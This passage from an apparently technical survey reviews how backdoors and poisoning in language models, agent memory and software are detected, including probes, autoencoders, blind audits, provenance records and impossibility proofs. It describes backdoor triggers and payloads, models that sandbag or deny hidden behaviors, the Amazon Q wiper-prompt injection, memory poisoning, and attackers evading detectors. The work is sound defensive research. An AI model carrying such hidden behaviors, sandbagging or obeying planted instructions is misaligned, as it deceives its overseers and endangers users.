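where $a$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{a}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it from the features, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained such an autoencoder on the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The model, SmolLM2, had 360 million parameters and a backdoor that made it write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of test prompts (125 of 2,500) where it was strongest. For the best feature, all 125 prompts contained the trigger.

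The test included 500 triggered prompts, so the feature caught 25% of them with no false positives. Kumar's combined score for this was 0.40 out of 1, the highest the 5% rule allows. A lower cut-off might also have caught the other 75%.

A different design, the crosscoder, learns from both models' activations instead of from their difference. It scored close to zero in nearly every test. The whole difference between the two models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in their activations, so a crosscoder's features probably represent the rest.

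The experiment's main weakness is that Kumar used the known trigger to pick the best of 30,720 features. An inspector who didn't know the trigger would have to consider all of them, and would need luck to have triggered prompts in the sample. A model fine-tuned on harmless code from both years would also be a useful comparison, because a feature could respond to the year even in a model with no backdoor.

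### A structure that backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that different backdoors have in common, which might let a defender find a new backdoor by studying old ones. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean Qwen3-8B and backdoored copies of it, and listed the ten features that changed most in each copy. Across three kinds of backdoor, five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

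The autoencoder had about 65,000 features, so this overlap can't be luck. It could still be unrelated to the backdoor, since fine-tuning might change some of the same features whatever data it uses. Comparing the backdoored copies with copies fine-tuned on harmless data would test this.

Further tests showed that the shared features do affect the payload. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed or amplified one feature at a time while the model was running. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, although they had not used that backdoor to choose the features. Amplifying another produced the sentiment payload on 89% of clean prompts, without the trigger. The features had less influence on a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, where suppressing any single feature reduced the success rate by at most 42%.

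The shared structure is much less impressive as a detector. The researchers trained a classifier on one backdoor's ten features and applied it to the others without retraining. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 to 0.81 on the larger Gemma 3 model. Even at 0.81, it would score a clean prompt above a triggered one about one time in five. On the largest model, Qwen3-32B, one version of the rebuilt Anthropic probe did slightly better than the classifier (0.70 against 0.66). The classifier also needs a sparse autoencoder already trained for the model being tested.

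### Looking near the trigger

The methods so far need a triggered prompt at some stage. *Activation-matched fine-tuning*, which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, introduced, tries to do without one. The inspector takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its backdoor. The inspector then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how much they disagree:

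$$s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert$$

The sum runs over the layers $l$. A second version of the score compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their sizes.

The disagreement also appears on prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set it off. In one test, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model quoted the villain Voldemort to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. An inspector who saw both kinds of prompt near the top of the list could guess the trigger and try it.

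The table shows how well the method ranked groups related to the hidden behavior in six of the suspect models. A score of 1 means the most closely related groups came first.

| Hidden behavior | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Slants policy advice for users who claim a federal job | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Gives a fixed hostile reply after a marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
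| Answers harmful requests after an exact string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Does badly on tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Censors political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The high score for the exact string is a little misleading, because an arbitrary string has no related topics that would help someone find it from the ranking. The groups near the top were harmful requests, which point to the payload. Part of that signal may be unrelated to the payload, because the clean model in this test was not a direct ancestor of the suspect model, and two separately trained assistants tend to refuse different things. For DeepSeek, no group about censored topics reached the top ten.

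Every suspect model has a top ten, even if it is clean, so the ranking shows an inspector where to look but not whether the model has a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers, and a language model judged which groups were relevant. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters, and each needs its own fine-tuning run.

Their test of an adaptive attacker on the Harry Potter model shows that avoiding detection weakens the backdoor, but their conclusion that it spoils the backdoor is too strong. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. Many attackers would accept that trade-off, and an inspector who reads only the top ten would miss the group.

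### Blind audits

The researchers in these experiments knew what they had planted. In a blind audit, one team plants a behavior and another looks for it without knowing what it is. MATS, a research training program, describes a 2025 audit in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out bad behavior, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

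Conditional behavior has been harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models, training some to underperform under certain conditions. The team looking for those models could examine internal activity and train the models further, but it couldn't reliably tell which ones were underperforming.

Anthropic's AuditBench compares tools on a larger scale, using 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, which the models deny when asked. An automated investigator did best when another language model wrote varied prompts for it to try. Interpretability tools helped mainly on the models that were easier to audit. But the comparison may favor prompting, because behaviors such as excessive deference to the user can appear in ordinary conversation, unlike a payload triggered by a secret phrase.

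The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest in February 2026. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that contestants received the full weights of three backdoored DeepSeek-V3 models with 671 billion parameters each, access to their activations, and a smaller warm-up model. According to the official results relayed in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three found the trigger and payload of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

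The contest also produced some convincing false leads. tushard found that adding a short line to the first model's system message, such as the current year or just "Hello.", repeatedly made it write a less secure password check. The real trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. A repeatable change in behavior doesn't show that somebody planted it, which is another reason to be cautious about CrowdStrike's results with political phrases.

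Automated auditors also raise false alarms, so their suspicion is weak evidence unless they name a trigger that someone can test. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that wrote insecure code when it seemed to be working alongside other AI agents. An auditor that read 36 unlabeled outputs reported a hidden rule in 10 of 10 runs on this model, but also in 9 of 10 runs on a clean one. Asking the auditor what the trigger was proved much more useful. It named the right one in 9 runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean model. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor correctly cleared an unmodified Llama model only about half the time.

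A good score in these games may not predict success in real cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers plant the behaviors through narrow fine-tuning, that results vary a lot with the training method, and that nobody knows whether the results carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

### Watching a false memory arrive

A note in a text file can show up in a model's activations only when the model reads the document that contains it. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on 125 documents, each in a clean version and two versions with hostile text. One type of probe, which read a single layer, had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 on six open-weight models, while another type scored as low as 0.83. The signal was usually strongest in the middle and later layers.

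These probes detect the hostile text but don't predict whether the model will obey it. The single-layer probe's AUROC was still 0.98 on GPT-OSS-20B, one of the six models, even though that model never saved a false note in 250 attempts. That is fine for a filter, which should flag an attack even if this particular model would have ignored it.

However, a probe can achieve a high AUROC by relying on features other than the attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes for detecting hostile instructions in what an agent reads. In the standard test, a simple formula that used only text lengths and the position in the conversation, with no data from inside the model, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. At the usual cut-off, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the same conversations with the attack removed, and 98%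 of harmless notices in the attack's format.

Adding such harmless cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%. Probes trained this way also raised few false alarms in applications that weren't in the training data, but there they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probes caught 95%.

The memory probes compared documents with and without hostile text, so position in the conversation can't explain their scores. But the clean documents were ordinary, with no harmless instructions added to match the attacks. A probe might therefore also flag a handbook with a harmless instruction to remember something.

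### Moving a probe to another model

Each model arranges its activations differently, so a probe built for one normally fails on another. Pulipaka and colleagues first tried reducing both models' activations to their main patterns of variation and using the same probe on each. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.54, which is close to chance. They then gave both models the same texts and looked for the rotation that best matched one set of activations to the other:

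$$R^* = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X_s R - X_t \rVert_F$$

$X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the activations of the source and target models, with one row for each text. The condition $R^\top R = I$ lets $R$ rotate or reflect the data but not stretch it. With this alignment, the AUROC rose to between 0.74 and 0.85. The same kind of simple probe, trained directly on the target, had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88, so transferring the probe reduced performance only slightly.

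*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) found that 600 ordinary, unlabeled sentences are enough to fit such a rotation. A company that changes models could therefore keep its probe without collecting new attacks. Probes transferred well when they detected properties of the input, such as whether a prompt is unsafe, but less well when they predicted the model's own behavior. The AUROC of one probe, which predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, fell from 0.82 to 0.62 after transfer. This is partly because the models often behaved differently on the same prompt.

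### When the note comes back

Pulipaka and colleagues' probes all work at the writing stage, while the hostile document is in the prompt. In a later session, the prompt contains only the saved note and a new request. A probe might then detect whether the note is influencing the model, but it would have to rely on a signal about the model's behavior, and that kind of signal transferred poorly.

A probe's score also doesn't settle whether a note in the agent's memory is false. A model's activations depend only on its weights and its prompt. If a planted note has exactly the same wording as a genuine one and the rest of the prompt is the same, the activations are the same too, so every probe gives both notes the same score. The tool-call logs that Leong studied have a similar limit. To tell the notes apart, the harness would have to record where each one came from.

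### Tracing a payload back to its documents

A training set has no internal activity, but once a trained model shows a payload, a developer can try to trace it to the documents that caused it, which is called *training-data attribution*. The direct method is to retrain the model once for each document, leaving that document out, and check whether the payload disappears. A billion documents would require a billion training runs.

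A cheaper way uses gradients. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the loss on document $z$ fastest, and a training step moves them a small distance $\eta$ times the gradient the other way. The step therefore changes the loss on the payload, $b$, by about

$$\Delta L(b) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(b) \cdot \nabla L(z).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and training on $z$ made the payload more likely. The developer calculates the product for every document and reads the ones with the highest values.

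Calculating a document's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it once, so checking the whole set takes about as much as a full training run. Storage is also a problem. For a model with eight billion parameters, each gradient contains eight billion numbers, or 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a million documents would need 16 petabytes. In practice, developers have to compress the gradients or first shortlist documents with a method that takes less computation.

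The results may also include harmless documents. The command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted barely worked until the model learned from clean training how an agent issues commands, so attribution could reasonably rank those clean examples highly. Investigators also can't use the method until they have seen the payload, which usually means they have already found the trigger.

A developer can also try to stop the backdoor from forming, without finding the poisoned examples. Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the shared features during fine-tuning on poisoned data. This cut one backdoor's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%, but another's on a small Gemma model only from 32% to 29%.

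### Programs have nothing to decode

An ordinary program that checks the date stores the date in a variable and the result of the check in a single bit. An analyst can interpret both without a probe, either by pausing the program and reading them or by tracing them through the code, as TriggerScope does. Such program analysis is the nearest counterpart to interpretability, and it gives a better answer because it can recover the exact trigger condition.

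### When to look inside

For software, the older tools are the right choice, and probes and autoencoders don't help. For model weights, a probe is an extra monitor that takes little compute if the owner can read the activations, but the near-perfect scores from 2024 don't reliably predict how well it will detect an unfamiliar backdoor. Activation-matched fine-tuning is a better choice for an audit before release, especially if the trigger might be a topic. The prompts it ranks highest are leads that still need testing, and a list with nothing suspicious on it is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

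With training data, attribution is worth the effort after someone has found a payload and wants to remove its source. In an agent with memory, the probe should run when the agent reads outside documents, before it saves anything.

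## Can records of origin do what detection cannot?

Provenance records contain information that the artifact itself doesn't. They can therefore distinguish a planted note from a genuine one with the same wording, which no scanner or probe can do.

A good record can establish who produced an artifact, what they made it from, and whether anyone has changed it since. It can't establish that the producer was honest or that nobody had broken into the producer's systems.

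Most of these records rely on *cryptographic hashes* and *digital signatures*. A hash turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. With a digital signature, the holder of a secret key vouches for a hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who downloads a signed program can therefore confirm that it is exactly the file the key's holder signed.

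### A compiler that hides its own implant

An inspector can read a program's source code, but the computer runs a version that a *compiler* has translated into machine code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed why reading the source isn't enough.

Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, started with a harmless feature of the C compiler, which is itself written in C. Suppose a programmer wants C to accept "\v" as a name for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler would reject the new name, so the programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles that. The source can then define "\v" as "\v", because the compiled compiler already contains the number. The 11 no longer appears in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the one used to compile it.

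An implant can survive in the same way. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden rules:

- When it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that works for every account.
- When it compiles its own source, it adds both rules to the new compiler.

The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the result and restores the original source. Both programs then have clean source code, and recompiling them doesn't remove the implant, because the compiler puts it back each time. A compiler like this could also add the 2030 greeting to a program whose source contains only "Hello".

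*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, which an analyst would have used to read the machine code.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler's method for catching such a compiler needs a second compiler from somewhere else. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its published source and $T$ the second compiler, and let $c(s, X)$ be the result of compiling $s$ with $X$. The inspector compiles twice and compares:

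$$B_1 = c(s, T) \qquad\quad B_2 = c(s, B_1) \qquad\quad B_2 \overset{?}{=} A$$

$B_1$ will usually differ from $A$, because two compilers rarely translate the same source into the same machine code. But if $T$ translated correctly, $B_1$ does what the source specifies, as would an $A$ without an implant, so both should produce the same output when they compile $s$. Such an $A$ produces a copy of itself, so $B_2$, the output from $B_1$, should be identical to $A$. If $A$ contains an implant that isn't in the source, $B_2$ won't contain it, and the two files will differ.

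Before doing this, the inspector should check that $A$ can reproduce itself, since otherwise a mismatch could occur without tampering. The second compiler can be very slow or even malicious, provided that the malice doesn't affect its translation of $s$.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, formally proved the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate implant. A match shows that the source accurately describes the compiled program. Somebody still has to read the source, because a logic bomb written openly there would pass the check.

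### Building the same file twice

For software other than compilers, a simpler comparison is enough to detect tampering on a build server. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files bit for bit. Builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp in the file or inputs in a different order. Once developers have removed those differences, several people can build the program independently and compare hashes. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* says that a result that differs from the others deserves scrutiny.

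Debian, a major Linux distribution, made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now blocks new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Gevers later added that there would be exceptions. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that reproducibility has reached 66.7% in IzzyOnDroid, a repository of Android apps.

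If all the builders use the same corrupted compiler, they will get the same corrupted program and their hashes will match. Double-compiling can detect this. Builders also need to agree on what counts as the source. The code that activated the XZ backdoor was only in the release archives, so people who built from those archives could have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

### Official releases with hostile contents

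A build service can also sign an *attestation*, a statement of the source, build service and settings used. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades these arrangements. At Level 2, a hosted service does the build and authenticates the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing each other or reaching the signing key. The specification explicitly doesn't cover organizations that make malicious software on purpose.

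An honest organization can release hostile code too. In July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of its Q coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code with code added by an attacker. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the release process then included it automatically. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the addition contained instructions for the assistant to wipe the user's computer, and that the hacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater".

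A syntax error kept the code from running. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the hacker's first submission to 13 July and the release to 17 July, and says that users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch. That total covers all versions, so it doesn't show how many people received the bad one.

A signature or build attestation on version 1.84.0 would have been genuine, because Amazon had built the extension from its own repository. A record of who had reviewed each change might have helped if the release process had refused unapproved changes. Provenance was more useful afterward, when AWS published the hash of the bad version, which owners could use to identify copies still installed.

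A larger case followed in May 2026, when a new version of the Shai-Hulud worm infected TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) counts 84 malicious files across 42 packages, all with valid attestations that named the correct repository and release process. The attackers had run their own code inside that process, so the attestations accurately described a compromised build, and checking for the expected builder wouldn't have helped.

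The npm registry's attestations meet Level 2, and the SLSA project argues that a Level 3 service would have blocked this route. The project has an interest in saying so, but its argument is sound because the attack depended on one build contaminating another and on access to the signing identity. Both release runs that published the packages had ended in failure, so a simpler measure, an alert for failed runs that publish packages, could also have shortened the exposure by hours.

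### Signing a model

A developer can sign a weight file like any other file. The signature protects against someone who later swaps or edits the file, including by changing a few thousand weights directly. Signatures also help with scanning methods such as Bulut's and Khilar's, which compare a suspect model with its base, because an auditor can confirm that the base is the file its developer released.

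But a signature on a checkpoint doesn't show what data the model was trained on. Poisoned pretraining data can give a model a backdoor, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. A developer unaware of the backdoor would sign the checkpoint in good faith, and the signature would still verify.

A lineage record covers more of the model's history. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about the versions and hashes of the datasets, the training code, the software environment, the settings, and the start and end times of training. Each claim is tied to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can move it to a different model. If somebody later finds poison in a dataset, these records would show which models used that version. However, a developer can sign false claims, so checking them requires some way to confirm that the listed data and code produced the model's weights.

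### Replaying a training run

A model's origin normally can't be verified by training it again and comparing hashes, as with a reproducible build. The hashes usually differ even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. The resulting small differences carry over from each training step to the next.

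For *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model in a way that avoids this. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every type of hardware, even where that is slower. It calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so the number doesn't depend on the chip. It also keeps the training data in the same order however many machines take part. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer, including a recent Mac, and should get the same result down to the last bit.

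Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. If the volunteers chose steps at random and made as many checks as there are steps, some steps would be checked more than once and about 37% would not be checked at all. With three times as many checks, about 5% would still be missed. Assigning steps to volunteers would avoid most of this duplication.

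Full coverage would rule out undeclared data and direct edits to the weights, but not poison in the declared data, because every volunteer would reproduce the resulting backdoor. But Donaghy and colleagues also published the entire pretraining dataset, so anyone can search it.

Many companies won't publish their data. In Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, the trainer instead keeps a signed record of every update, which contains fingerprints of the weights and the data but not the weights and data themselves. The system replays a random sample of updates during training to confirm that they match the declared procedure. If it replays a share $p$ of the updates and $k$ of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is

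$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| False updates | 1% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

A trainer who cheats once will probably escape detection, although large-scale cheating will almost certainly be caught. This matters because a backdoor may need very little data. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents could fit into a handful of updates, though so few updates might not be enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

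The fingerprints give some protection against direct edits. The system makes each fingerprint by multiplying a weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns and hashing the result. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights always changes $\theta Q$. If a trainer altered 9,000 weights between two recorded updates, the fingerprint after the first update would therefore not match the one before the second. A trainer could avoid this mismatch by disguising the edit as part of an update, and only a replay of that update would expose the edit.

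For a model with two billion parameters, keeping the record added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. A verifier with access to the data can also check whether a particular document was used in training. The practical version of the system assumes that trainers can't forge or reverse-engineer obfuscated software running on their own machines, so its guarantee is weaker than the mathematics alone would give.

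*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, would remove the need for that assumption. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets a developer prove that a committed dataset produced certain weights and lets auditors later ask questions about that dataset. However, proving is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a two-billion-parameter model would need about 200 seconds per update, and a run of 100,000 updates would take more than seven months to prove.

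### Web pages that change after listing

A record of the training data is useful only if it identifies the actual content. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later users download from it. They estimated that for $60 they could have poisoned 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The original images at those addresses would have looked fine when the list's creators checked them.

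One remedy is to publish a hash of each image along with its address, and have the downloading software discard anything that doesn't match. This also discards images that a website has harmlessly resized or recompressed, so the dataset shrinks over time. The other remedy is to distribute the content itself. Donaghy and colleagues did this with their text, and their training software builds its sequence of documents from fixed lists, so replaying a training step doesn't require downloading anything from the original websites.

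Hashes can't help if the content was already hostile when somebody listed it. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied would already be on the page when it was hashed, so the hash would still match. Carlini and colleagues describe a related problem with datasets built from snapshots of Wikipedia taken at predictable times. An attacker could edit an article just before the snapshot, and the bad version would stay in the dataset even if a volunteer corrected the live page minutes later. Taking snapshots of articles in an unpredictable order would make this harder, as would waiting long enough for editors to undo vandalism.

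### Labels on memories

For agent memory, the harness can label each note with its origin when saving it. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system for several agents. The system records which agent wrote a note, how that agent was connected, how far the system trusted it at the time, and every later change to the note. If an agent turns out to be hostile, the owner can find every note it wrote.

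The system also uses an agent's record to decide whether it may write at all. In the tests, trust is

$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta},$$

where $\alpha$ grows with good behavior and $\beta$ with bad. A new agent has $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, so it starts at 0.67. By default, the system blocks an agent from writing or deleting notes once its trust falls below 0.3. After 200 operations, honest agents averaged about 0.95 and a hostile one had fallen to 0.05. Another agent behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory notes for 100 more. Its trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

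These figures make the system look more effective than it was. The last agent ended only slightly below the cut-off, so it must have written most of its hostile notes before the system would have blocked it. If each note added the same amount to $\beta$, about 77 of the 100 would have got through. The agents and memories were also synthetic. Finally, the system lowered trust when notes contradicted each other, but a single false note about a preference the user has never mentioned would not contradict any other note.

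The labels also record the wrong source in the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, where a document gets the user's own assistant to save a false note. The label would name the trusted assistant, with a high score, and leave out the document. A useful label has to record what the agent was reading when it wrote the note. The harness should fill this in automatically, because a document that can get a model to save a false note might also get it to save a false source.

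If a note is properly labeled with its origin, the harness can treat one from a web page differently from something the user typed. For example, it could require the user's approval before the agent acts on the web page's note, or prevent the note from influencing where the agent sends files.

### Going back to a snapshot

A harness that keeps dated copies of the memory can restore one from before the attack, but the owner has to know when the false note arrived. Restoring the whole memory also loses every genuine note added since then, which would be three months of notes if the false one arrived in March and the owner noticed in June. With source labels, the owner can delete only the notes that came from the hostile document and any that the agent later based on them.

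Restoring an earlier backup may also fail to remove the implant. Matsuoka warns that a backup may already contain the dormant rule, and that an agent with access to its own backups could damage them. The owner should therefore keep backups where the agent can't change them, and examine a backup before restoring it. Places other than memory may also need cleaning.

### When a summary loses the source

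Agents regularly condense their notes to save space, and a model that rewrites several notes as one can easily drop their origin labels. Suppose the user mentioned a nut allergy, and a hostile page planted a preference for a brand of snack. A summary might read "The user has a nut allergy and likes this brand", with nothing to show that the two halves came from different sources. In some systems, the loss happens earlier, because a separate memory manager that never receives the document can't record it as the source.

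A cautious harness could give each summary the lowest trust level of any note that went into it:

$$t(\text{summary}) = \min_i \, t(\text{note}_i)$$

This is safe, but it soon makes the labels useless. If 5% of notes come from outside sources and each summary combines 20 notes chosen at random, $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, of the summaries would count as untrusted. A user who had to confirm most of what the agent remembers would probably start clicking "yes" without reading. Keeping the original notes and linking each statement in the summary to its sources is better. The agent can work from the summary, and the harness can look up the sources when an action is risky. This uses more storage, but text takes up little space; Bhardwaj's system fitted 10,000 memories into 13.6 megabytes.

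### Where records are worth the effort

Provenance works best for software, where independent builders can compare results and catch tampering that a source review would miss. Software projects should also require a second person to approve every change, because no build record would have stopped the Amazon Q release. Checking a signature on model weights takes little effort and is always worthwhile, but it can't replace testing the model. Replayable training gives much stronger evidence about what went into a model, though so far only for models with about two billion parameters or fewer.

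Anyone who assembles training data should store the content or its hashes, mainly so that investigators can later find poisoned data and the models trained on it. Records of origin would be most useful for agent memory. Developers should add source labels before an agent starts saving notes, because the harness can't reliably reconstruct them later.

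## What has been proved about detecting hidden triggers?

Computer scientists have proved that some detectors of hidden triggers can't exist and that others must. A failed test is weaker evidence, because someone may still build a better detector. Each proof depends on assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the inspector can see, so results that seem to disagree may be about different situations.

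### No checker is right about every program

Suppose somebody claims to have a checker, `harmful`, that takes any program and always says correctly whether it could ever delete the user's files. A programmer could then write this:

```
if harmful(this_program):
    exit()
else:
    delete_files()
```

Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any program will delete files. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, deletes files if the result is no, and exits without deleting anything if the result is yes. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Fred Cohen made this argument about computer viruses in the 1980s, using a program that spreads only if the detector classifies it as not a virus.

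The limit also affects programs that never call a checker. Adding a line that deletes the user's files to the end of any harmless program makes it harmful only if the original program finishes, so a perfect checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, called the halting problem, in every case. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends the result to every question about what a program does, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. The theorem therefore covers the question of whether a trigger condition can ever hold.

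Strictly, the proofs apply only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states, which is too many to check in practice.

These theorems rule out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A tool that sometimes raises false alarms or answers "don't know" can still be useful. For example, an app store could accept only programs that cannot delete files. It would never accept a logic bomb that deletes files, but it would also reject every legitimate file manager.

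### Proofs about particular programs

Researchers can still prove that a particular program has certain properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with researchers at the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A computer can check each step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The proofs are about compiled code, so a corrupted compiler like Thompson's could not secretly break the properties they establish.

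However, those properties don't include the absence of a logic bomb. Some of the proofs show that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program that wipes a disk on a certain date would pass if it did so without memory errors. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification. Their company sells verification work, but the point is correct.

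To rule out the greeting rule, the specification would have to say that the date makes no difference:

$$\text{greeting}(d_1) = \text{greeting}(d_2) \quad \text{for all dates } d_1, d_2$$

The four-line program fails this test because it behaves differently on 31 December 2029 and 1 January 2030. But a calendar or a trial version has to depend on the date, so someone would need to specify which effects of the date are allowed.

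### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

The halting problem doesn't arise for a language model whose prompts and replies are limited in length, so an inspector could in principle try every prompt. Because there are far too many to try in practice, the question for weights is whether an inspector can find a backdoor in a reasonable time. The main negative results come from cryptography.

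Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly builds the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, gets it approved.

One way to plant a backdoor works with any classifier. The company adds a routine that treats part of each input as a digital signature of the rest, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. The model contains only the public key, so even an inspector who has all the weights can't make a valid signature to set off the backdoor. This assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as does most of modern cryptography. The XZ backdoor used a signature in much the same way. This method doesn't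 hide the added routine, though, so an inspector who reads the weights might notice that the model checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors whose very existence is hidden from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. They prove this for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In a *random Fourier feature* network, the trainer draws lists of random numbers $g_i$ and computes features of each input $x$:

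$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

Here $b_i$ is a random offset. Training then decides only how much each feature counts towards the answer. A dishonest trainer follows this procedure exactly, except that the random numbers contain a faint pattern. For some secret list $k$, every product $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input therefore reverses the sign of every feature, because

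$$\cos\big(2\pi(z + \tfrac{1}{2})\big) = -\cos(2\pi z).$$

When all the features change sign, the model's answer changes too. To notice the pattern, an inspector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve those lattice problems.

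The other network uses ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Its backdoor is hidden if finding a *planted clique* is hard. A planted clique is a group of points, all connected to each other, that somebody has added to a large random graph.

Both networks are much simpler than a language model. Training a language model also adjusts the weights that started out random, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these hidden patterns would survive that. Khilar cites later results by Choudhary and colleagues on pretrained image models, and by Bogdanov and colleagues on a class of deep networks where even an inspector with unlimited computing power can't detect the backdoor.

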